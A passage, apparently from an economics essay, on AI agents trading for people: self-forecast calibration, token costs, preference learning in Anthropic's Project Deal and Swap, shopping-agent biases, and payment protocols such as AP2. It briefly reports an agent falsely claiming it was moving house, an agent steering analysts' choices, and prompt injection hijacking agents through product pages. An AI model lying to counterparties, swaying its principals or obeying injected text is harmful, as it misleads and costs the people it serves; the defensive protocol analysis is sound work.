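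The average forecast rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0. Calibration error, the average gap between stated chances and success rates among tasks with similar forecasts, fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the shortfall from full information narrowed only from 24 cents to 23.

For example, suppose an agent can complete 80 percent of tasks at a cost of $0.10 each. If it estimates an 80 percent chance of success every time, it bids $0.625 on every task, wins three auctions in eight and makes an average profit of 5.6 cents per task. If it knows which tasks it can do, it bids $0.10 on those, skips the rest and makes an average of 32.4 cents. The agent is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the 27-cent difference comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it can do. The card mostly gave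 the models their averages, and even with it their combined skill was −0.022, still slightly worse than quoting the base rate.

The card may also have shifted profit between models. Gemini earned 59 percent of the six models' combined profit before the card was introduced. Seeing a record of its overconfidence should make Gemini bid higher and win less often, which could offset gains by GPT models that had begun to bid more boldly.

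Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether looking for bugs improves a model's judgement or only makes it more cautious. They asked models to estimate how likely finished software patches were to work, then asked again with an instruction to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration than the instruction did. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failed ones, which suggests that it found some real faults, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

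If an agent has some ability to tell which tasks it can complete but isn't using it, shifting its confidence by the same amount on every task can still raise its profit. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models chose almost rationally given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profit rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could complete. GPT-4.1 had a similar record but kept accepting contracts and made almost nothing.

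### Newer models and harder tasks

Underconfidence disappears on harder work. Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to forecast their chance of success before starting each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where fixes usually involve several files. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99 percent, but it succeeded on only 22 percent of the tasks. Discrimination ranged from 0.53 for Gemini to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, with wide margins of error. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, perhaps because a plausible patch raises a model's confidence even when the patch is wrong.

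*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same pattern on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on such tasks, was overconfident by 13 points on an easier set and 15 on a harder one. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small Qwen model both forecast an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the Qwen model in none. A buyer who saw only these identical forecasts would have hired the cheaper model.

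GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. Always forecasting its average success rate of 72.8 percent would have scored 0.198 or better, so it too had no positive skill. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), which tested agents that act in a physical or simulated space, reports that eight models generally expected near-complete success beforehand and still overestimated their results afterward.

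There is some evidence of progress. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The models stated their confidence after finishing each task, when they had more information than an agent has when it bids.

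The most important part of the MarketBench finding therefore still holds, since newer agents have trouble predicting which tasks they will fail. Whether they are overconfident or underconfident varies more. The GPT models were underconfident on tasks they mostly solved, while agents facing harder tasks have generally been overconfident. A buyer who adjusted every GPT bid upward because of MarketBench would be making a mistake on difficult work.

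### Why token use is hard to forecast

An agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at each step. If it opens a 5,000-token file with 30 model calls left, that file adds about 150,000 input tokens to the run. Small differences early in a run can therefore become large differences in cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most expensive of four runs on the same software task typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

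Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect the code before forecasting their token use on 500 tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent as much. If six agents each spent as much on forecasting as Sonnet did before bidding for the same job, their forecasts would together cost nearly twice as much as the job itself.

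Before a task starts, outside forecasters have a limited advantage over the agent itself. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs to forecast how many tokens GPT-5.4 would use on a software task. Before the task began, the statistical model's forecast was off by 144,000 tokens on average and GPT-5.4's own by 152,000. The difference was larger when both gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. The statistical model's ranges contained it 82.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4's 52.7 percent. The range can matter more than the single best guess to a fixed-price bidder, who pays for any overrun.

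Cost forecasts improve once there is some completed work to measure. After each step, the statistical model's estimates of the remaining cost were on average 28 percent more accurate than those of the best alternative. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used one trial run of a new task to predict its cost under other prompts and effort settings, and reached a correlation of 0.72. The test covered only five tasks. A trial run also means paying for the job once before quoting for it, which makes sense for work a buyer will repeat many times but not for a single repair.

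Agents themselves make less use of what they see during a run. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate at every step how much more they would need to spend, or to declare the task impossible. All five tended to underestimate the remaining spending in all four test settings. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Even so, stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

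### Training and outside correction

Fradkin and Krishnan want developers to train agents in self-assessment. One way is to reward an agent according to the Brier score of its forecasts of its own success. The agent then earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30 percent, saying 30 percent earns an average of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while saying 90 percent earns 0.43.

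Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model this way on simulated household chores. At each step, the model stated its chance of eventually finishing the job, and its reward depended on how well that figure matched the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent worse at the chores. A model can get much of this improvement by learning its average success rate. But discrimination in the first few steps also rose, by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a version trained only to state its confidence in the right format. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which chores it was likely to fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore, but this matters less for bidding because an agent bids before it attempts the job.

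Teaching models to predict their costs has been harder. Lin and colleagues trained another small Qwen model on a box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy in judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. But the ranges it predicted for how many more tokens it would use contained the true number 47 percent of the time after training, up from 10.5 percent. Models trained on one kind of task also kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score when tested on another, so an agent that takes varied work might need training on each kind.

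The alternative is to leave the agent unchanged and correct its forecasts from outside. In Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus sapiens*, Krishnan recommends this for both confidence and cost estimates. The calibrator in *Agora* groups similar tasks, learns how far stated confidence differs from results in each group, and can keep adjusting as new results arrive. It can therefore correct an agent that is well calibrated on algebra but overconfident on geometry, which a single average correction cannot do. It also makes bids from different agents comparable, a benefit that MarketBench's auctions could not show because each had only one bidder.

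Such corrections depend on records of similar work. With its calibrator, *Agora* scored 71.9 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.1 percent for the stronger of its two models alone. On scientific programming, it scored 44.4 percent, compared with 44.2 percent. The calibrator had learned from competitive programming, and its designers suggest that the difference between the two kinds of programming limited the gain. A buyer of unusual work will often lack records of similar work too.

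### Quoting a schedule

A single price also doesn't let the buyer choose a budget, which the buyer might want to do because many agents succeed more often when they can spend more. Fradkin and Krishnan propose that agents instead quote a schedule that gives, for each token budget, the chance of success, the expected time, and an outline of how the agent would divide its effort between searching, using tools and revising.

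Suppose an agent offers a 50 percent chance of success for $0.50, 70 percent for $1 and 80 percent for $3, and the buyer pays whether or not the attempt works. For a job worth $10, the expected value minus the cost is $4.50, $6 and $5, so the buyer should choose the $1 budget. For a job worth $50, the figures are $24.50, $34 and $37, so the $3 budget is best. The buyer can make this choice without knowing how the agent works or telling it what the job is worth.

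A useful schedule must specify who will check the work. In tests by Suvarna and colleagues, a small Qwen model solved 42 percent of the easier tasks with one attempt. With 32 attempts, at least one was correct on 85 percent of the tasks, but when the model had to pick its own best attempt, it chose a correct one on only 54 percent. The agent could honestly offer an 85 percent success rate to a buyer who has reliable tests, but only about 54 percent to a buyer who doesn't.

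The budgets in a schedule also have to be limits set in advance, because actual spending is a poor guide to success. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising among the more expensive runs of a task, in which agents often reopened and edited the same files repeatedly. A run may be expensive because the agent is stuck, so a low success rate among expensive runs doesn't show that a larger budget would hurt.

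Fradkin and Krishnan see schedules, which list an agent's chance of success at each spending limit, as the next step once agents can reliably forecast a single probability. A schedule requires several such forecasts, and most agents cannot yet make one that is more accurate than using their average success rate. For routine work, a buyer or operator could build the schedule from records of how often the agent succeeded on similar jobs under each spending limit.

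## What agents must know about the people they represent

An agent that buys or sells for someone has to judge what that person wants, usually from little information. Suppose it is told to find a used bike for under $100. It still doesn't know whether the person would prefer a $60 bike with worn brakes or a $90 bike in good condition, or how much extra they would pay to have one by Saturday. A ranking of every possible bike would settle these choices, but ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to expect anyone to rank.

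*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to writing a complete contract, which is rarely feasible. The agent has to fill the gaps, and it may do so with assumptions from its training or cues on the page it is reading. Even the $100 budget can mislead the agent, because the buyer's reservation price for a particular bike may be much lower.

People give short instructions partly by choice. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people who delegate weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save. But more effort doesn't always help, because people may not know all their preferences in advance. Kiesling, in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, describes a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The family can set priorities beforehand, but it discovers some of its preferences only when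 it sees a result it didn't mean to ask for. Kiesling therefore expects stating preferences to become a bigger constraint than carrying out trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) makes a similar point about market design, which was limited first by traders' rationality, then by speed, then by control over the order of transactions, and now by how much participants can report about what they want.

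### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market among its employees to test how well agents could trade for people after a short interview. Claude asked participants what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded in four parallel copies of the market, each with the same people and goods. In the one copy whose deals counted, the agents had over 500 items to trade and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

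Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. Some of the odder results came from things the agents didn't know. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase did in a sense match his tastes accurately, which Anthropic found uncanny, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who already has one. An agent therefore needs to know what its principal owns as well as what they like.

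While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, another agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The outing went ahead, but inventing a detail about a principal's circumstances could do serious damage in a negotiation over a lease or a loan.

### Stronger and weaker agents

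Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku, and of telling an agent to bargain aggressively. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

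| Difference | Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| | Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| | Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| | Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions | Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| | Price received, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
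| | Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth 12 or 13 percent of the average price on each deal. In the market that counted, participants averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so the two price effects add up to about $14 per person. Some of the advantage came from the asking price, before any haggling. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Anthropic notes that the estimates might overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

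People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) explains that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This is true of most purchases, but it doesn't quite fit the survey, because Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results.

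Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so there may be a modest preference for the stronger agent's results that the survey was too small to detect. A difference of a few dollars per item may also be hard to notice when the bundles contain different goods. People who can't tell that their agent is costing them money have little reason to replace it.

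The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models. One participant, Brian, wanted his agent to start with very low offers, while another, Mark, didn't want colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. For buyers, the p-value implies a margin of error from paying about $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as the stronger model did without the experiment detecting it. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas their models were randomly assigned. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find effects from the way people prompt their agents.

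Tough instructions can be expected to matter on theoretical grounds. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal often gains by delegating to someone less desperate to reach agreement, and that an AI agent's preferences are, in theory, easier to choose than a human negotiator's. But if both sides give tough instructions, they can lose a deal that would have benefited both. Suppose again that a bike is worth $90 to the buyer and $30 to the seller. If the buyer tells its agent to pay no more than $50, and the seller tells its agent to accept no less than $60, the agents can't agree on a price, and the buyer and seller lose the $60 they would have gained between them.

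### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, directly measured how well each agent understood its principal, which Project Deal had not done. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched the books and negotiated trades on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

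The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent put about 27 of them in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

An accuracy of 61 percent is still a shaky basis for trading, because an agent must compare two books to decide whether to accept a swap. Suppose two agents agree to a swap because each believes its person would prefer the other's book, and each belief independently has a 61 percent chance of being right. Both people then gain in 37 percent of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48 percent, and both lose in 15 percent. Agents could improve these odds by accepting only books they rank much higher than their own, since mistakes should be more common between books that a person likes about equally. Better negotiation would not help, because both agents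 already got the swap they wanted.

Anthropic similarly concluded that the agents on the real trading floors traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

The researchers also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger support for the finding in Project Deal, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves and repeated the same market many times. A stronger model may also infer more from the same five minutes of conversation, but it can't reliably guess a fact that never came up, such as which snowboard someone owns. A longer conversation may therefore help a principal more than tougher instructions would.

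### Volunteers from one company

Both projects used real belongings and tastes, which most experiments on bargaining between agents lack. Project Deal's comparison of models is also fairly safe from the objection that its participants were unusual, because it assigned Opus at random and its main estimates compare the same person or item under different models. Results from an unrepresentative group can still show that a stronger agent gets better prices for that group's members.

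Figures such as the 61 percent agreement on books or the 46 percent who would pay are much harder to generalise from. Anthropic describes the volunteers for Project Deal as having "a possibly abnormal willingness to let AI play an influential role in their lives". People who work at the company that makes Claude probably know what to tell it. Their tastes may also be closer than most people's to Claude's default guesses, though neither project tested this against a different group. Only 52 of the 69 participants in Project Deal finished the survey, and the other 17 may have been less enthusiastic.

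The stakes were also low, since a bad trade meant losing a used book or part of a budget their employer had provided. Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would represent a tenant against a property company, or how a Claude user would fare against a stronger model from another developer.

### When mistakes average out

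Hadfield and Koh describe two distortions that can arise in a market when agents buy on behalf of people they only partly understand. First, those people get the wrong goods at the going prices, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. Second, if the agents' mistakes change total demand, prices no longer reflect what people want, so they stop carrying the information that Hayek valued them for. This second distortion affects everyone, including people who shop for themselves.

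The second distortion disappears if the market is large enough that no single buyer moves the price much, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 kilograms of rice, and each agent independently orders about 3 kilograms too much or too little, with equal probability. The households get the wrong amounts, but the total will typically be within about 300 kilograms of the 100,000 they want, so the price barely moves. If every agent instead orders 1 kilogram too much, each household's mistake is smaller, but total demand rises by 10 percent and the price of rice rises although nobody wants more of it.

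The condition that mistakes average zero can fail even when agents favour neither option. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer one novel and 40 percent prefer another, and every agent has a 61 percent chance of picking the one its reader prefers. The more popular novel loses more sales than it gains, because it has more readers whose agents can pick wrongly. Its share falls from 60 percent to about 52. Agents' ignorance of what their readers prefer can therefore hide most of a difference in popularity, even in a very large market with independent mistakes.

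Hadfield and Koh write that the conditions could also fail if agents were systematically biased toward certain marketplaces or if a third party manipulated their choices. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

Distorted choices can sometimes benefit consumers, however. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which the gap between what people want and what agents choose can lower prices enough to outweigh the harm from the mistakes. This could happen, for example, if agents treat two brands as interchangeable when some buyers prefer one, which forces the sellers to compete harder.

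### Biases in shopping agents

Experiments on shopping agents suggest that they often err in the same direction. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online store and let agents based on several leading models shop there. According to Columbia Business School, the store displayed eight products in a fixed grid over thousands of simulated sessions. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it carried a "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" badge. A product's position was therefore unrelated to its quality.

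All the models nevertheless favoured the top row, though the size of this effect varied. Hadfield and Koh warn about this kind of shared bias because it doesn't cancel out as the number of buyers grows. Each model also concentrated its purchases on a few products, but the favoured products differed between models. A seller could therefore gain or lose many customers when a popular shopping agent switches to a new model, without any change in what shoppers want.

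An experiment at the MIT Media Lab compared how agents and people responded to changes in the order of products, their prices and ratings, and nudges, which were short persuasive texts. Agents reacted far more strongly than people to all the changes, and nudges consistently shifted agents' choices between otherwise identical products. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a buyer may well want an agent to pay more attention to price. The response to nudges is clearer evidence of bias, but it harms the buyer only when a nudge outweighs a real difference in price or quality.

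Sellers' writing can have a similar effect. Baronchelli describes work by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between comparable goods, some described by people and some by language models. The models tended to favour the machine-written descriptions, and did so more than human evaluators. An agent told only to find a good product could therefore penalise sellers who write their own advertisements, which few of the people it represents would want.

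### Better ways to learn what someone wants

An agent can't always learn what a person needs by asking more questions, because the person may not know the answers. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker who asks an agent for boots and specifies a size, price and colour. The hiker doesn't know that tread depth affects which terrain is safe, so they can't give a useful answer to a question about it.

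Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features into three groups, using a distinction from economics. People can immediately state a preference about a search feature, such as price. They need to see examples before they can judge an experience feature, such as a style of neckline, and they need an explanation before they can judge a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics. Which group a feature belongs to depends on the person, because an expert can answer questions that a beginner can't.

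The researchers tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so the figures don't show whether people would have kept those preferences after wearing the sweater.

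Saracay and colleagues then built a test with simulated shoppers based on records of real people's choices of clothes, films and books. An agent had five turns of conversation, in which it could ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then recommended five items, and the shopper picked one using only the preferences formed so far. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a shopper's full preferences at the start, it was 94.3 percent accurate. When it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 percent on any of the three kinds of product.

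Part of the problem was that the agents relied too much on questions, with GPT-5.2 asking a median of nine. For clothes, the simulated shoppers had potential preferences about 37 features on average but were aware of only about four at the start. Questions alone could bring out only about six. The agents' reports also left out or misdescribed features, so shoppers sometimes failed to recognise the right item among the recommendations. The scoring is harsh, since a sweater almost identical to the target counts as a complete miss, but the gap between 94.3 and 27.6 percent is still large. It shows that the model could find the item once it knew what the shopper wanted, but struggled to learn what that was. The agents in Project Swap similarly traded well on poor information.

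The drawback of examples and explanations is that they let the agent influence the preferences it is supposed to learn. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent can't simply have guessed what the analysts already thought. A first-time buyer of hiking boots is probably no harder to sway than a professional at work, and may be satisfied with a purchase mainly because the agent explained why it was a good one.

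An agent can also learn what its owner wants from repeated decisions. Kiesling describes an electricity-trading project in which thermostats, water heaters and car batteries bid according to their owners' preferences and adjust to the market price. An owner who wakes up in a cold house can change the settings before the next night. The agent learns from the owner's reaction to a real outcome, and each mistake does little harm. This works less well for a purchase that someone makes once in ten years.

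For such purchases, an agent has to decide when to guess and when to ask, which Hadfield and Koh leave as an open design question. A simple rule is to compare the expected cost of a wrong guess with the cost of an interruption. Suppose an agent has a 61 percent chance of choosing the better of two bikes, a wrong choice would cost its principal $20, and answering a question takes $2 worth of attention. Guessing costs $7.80 on average, so the agent should ask, provided its principal can answer. If it were choosing between two books with the same chance of being right, and a mistake cost $3, guessing would cost $1.17 on average and the agent should go ahead. The rule depends on the agent knowing how reliable its guesses are. If it wrongly put its chance of choosing the better bike at 95 percent, it would estimate the cost of guessing at $1 and buy one without asking.

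## Identity, authority and payment

Even when an agent knows exactly what its principal wants, it still has to get an unfamiliar merchant to sell it the item. AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, is an open protocol, a shared set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, for $199. The buyer sets a limit of $200 and leaves the agent to complete the purchase. A person would find the shoes, pay by card and keep the receipt. An agent has to do the same through systems that expect a human at almost every step.

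### Finding a seller

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino point out that sellers design their websites for human readers, so an agent can easily miss something. Two protocols now provide descriptions written for software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool, such as a shop's stock search. Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP services, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent hands work to another whose tools, memory and plans it cannot see.

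Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its own website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the version that became final in March 2026, compares the card's list of skills to product copy, because other agents read it when deciding where to send work. A buyer should treat the list with the same caution as an advertisement. The fixed address helps only agents that already know which website to visit, so directories are still necessary.

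An attacker who alters a seller's agent card can send the buyer's requests to a different server or remove the login requirement, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. A cryptographic signature lets the buyer's agent detect the change, provided the agent already trusts the signing key. Signing is optional in A2A, and a valid signature doesn't show that the seller has the goods it offers.

### Showing who the agent is

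Websites recognise people by their passwords, codes sent to their phones and sometimes their passports. An agent has none of these. If a buyer shares a password with an agent, the shop can't tell the agent from the buyer, and the agent can do anything the account allows.

OAuth, a standard many websites already use, avoids sharing the password. The buyer logs in on a page the shop trusts and approves limited access, and the agent receives an access token, which is a digital pass. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated July 28, 2026, uses OAuth. Its access tokens are short-lived and work at only one server, according to WorkOS (2026), so a thief who steals one from the shoe shop can't use it at the bank. But services can use the protocol without any of these checks. A valid token also doesn't settle what the agent may do with it. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization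 After the 2026-07-28 Spec* gives the example of an agent that may call a company's tools but should not necessarily be able to delete a customer.

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino worry that identity systems are too slow for agents that appear and vanish thousands of times a second, because a certificate can take minutes to issue and an agent might exist for only milliseconds. The problem seems less urgent for language-model agents, which usually need seconds or minutes to do anything useful. The person or company behind an agent also lasts much longer, and can hold the permanent identity while each agent carries a temporary credential.

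The concern about chains of agents is more serious. A shopping agent might hire helpers and give them some of its authority to spend. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino suggest passes that a holder can narrow but never widen, so an agent with authority to spend $200 could give a helper a pass for $50. This limits what each helper can spend but not their total, since eight helpers with $50 passes could spend $400 unless someone keeps a running total. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

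### Registries and self-issued identities

A central registry can check who runs an agent before listing it, and remove the agent after a fraud. But it can also exclude honest competitors or raise its fees, and its mistakes affect everyone who relies on it. The alternative is a decentralised identifier, which an agent's owner creates without anyone's approval by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key signs messages, and the public key lets others check the signatures.

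A self-issued identity is weak because replacing it costs almost nothing. A seller that cheats a buyer out of $50 can abandon its name and start again under a new one, which also undermines any reputation system built on those names. If a registry required a $100 deposit for each identity and kept it after the first fraud, the same seller would lose a net $50 each time.

The two approaches can work together. For example, a bank could sign a statement that a particular key belongs to one of its customers. The key then shows that the same party has returned, and the statement identifies that party. AP2 allows something similar. In one of its two trust models, a shop trusts an issuer of user credentials, and a buyer can use one credential with many agents. In the other, the shop trusts the company that provides the agent. The second model is simpler to start with but harder to expand. With 50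 agent companies and 1,000 shops, the shops could have to make 50,000 separate trust decisions, compared with 5,000 if they relied on five credential issuers.

### Proving what the agent may spend

AP2 uses signed documents called mandates to prove an agent's authority. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the companies handling the payment check it. When the buyer won't be there to approve the purchase, each mandate has an open version, which states the buyer's conditions, and a closed version for one purchase.

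For the sneakers, the agent first drafts the conditions: this model and size, from this shop, for at most $200. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the conditions to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the open mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them.

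The buyer can now leave. The agent fills a cart, the shop signs it, and the agent signs two closed mandates for it, each containing a hash of the signed cart, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price or the item, the hash no longer matches. The shop and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the buyer's conditions before completing the sale. In the sample, the open mandates expire after an hour, and the agent signs the final checkout 19 seconds after the buyer's approval.

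AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a product page. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent could still buy the sneakers at a bad moment, but it couldn't spend $2,000 at another shop. It might also try to use the same open mandate for two carts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids this unless the first attempt has been rejected. Because a hijacked agent could ignore that rule, the protection depends on ordinary code that controls the agent's signing key, and on payment companies, which may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to.

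An authentic mandate also doesn't show that the agent understood its principal. In another AP2 example, someone asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can check the number of tickets and the price, but the agent has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets. If the buyer approves that list without looking closely, the signatures will all be valid even if the seats are wrong. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of the request, and lets an uncertain seller ask the buyer to return and confirm, but these steps help only if the buyer notices the mistake.

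### Narrow limits and broad authority

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built, sets the narrowest limits. Its payment token, described in *Delegate payment*, allows one charge by one merchant for one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. An AP2 mandate can be equally strict or can let an agent make repeated purchases within a total budget.

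Suppose someone uses an agent to buy 20 items a month at $50 each, and each approval takes $2 worth of attention. Approving every purchase costs $40 a month. A single $1,000 mandate costs $2 but exposes the whole $1,000 if someone hijacks the agent. Four weekly mandates of $250 cost $8 and limit the loss to $250, provided the buyer notices the problem before renewing. The extra $6 reduces the possible loss by $750, so weekly mandates are worth it if the chance of a hijacking is above 0.8 percent a month.

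Strict limits on what an agent may buy work better when the buyer already knows the product than when the agent has to search for one. AP2's standard condition on items lists product codes, but a buyer who wants a used bike can't list the code of one the agent hasn't found yet. Developers can add new kinds of conditions, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it, and "in good condition" doesn't have one. The buyer must either return to approve the bike or leave the item open and rely on a small budget, which limits the loss but doesn't ensure that the bike is any good.

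### An offer both sides can read

Programs that exchange prices need to agree on the units. In one example from the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the number 10000 means $100, because the protocol counts US prices in cents. In an example from x402, a protocol for paying with digital currency, the same number means one cent, because the protocol counts millionths of a digital dollar. AP2's documentation requires price limits in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read this figure as cents would block purchases above about a dollar.

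A2A gives agents a common way to track an exchange. A request can become a task with a recorded status, so a seller that needs the shoe size can mark the task as requiring input, and later as completed or rejected. The messages can contain ordinary text, so two agents can follow A2A and still disagree about what "lightly used" means. AP2 leaves the format of catalogues and carts to other protocols, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol defines its own, with standard requests for creating, changing and completing a checkout.

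### Paying

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino describe several ways card payments hinder agents. Fraud checks treat rapid sequences of purchases as suspicious, settlement takes a day or two, and a typical fee is $0.30 plus a percentage. The fixed fee hardly matters for $199 sneakers. Both AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol can use ordinary cards. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the buyer's AI service sends the card details and spending limits to the merchant's payment company, which returns the single-use token. The service passes the token to the merchant, who takes the payment as usual.

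A published protocol may still have few users. OpenAI launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy inside ChatGPT. Eco's *Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it, but that work on the protocol continued.

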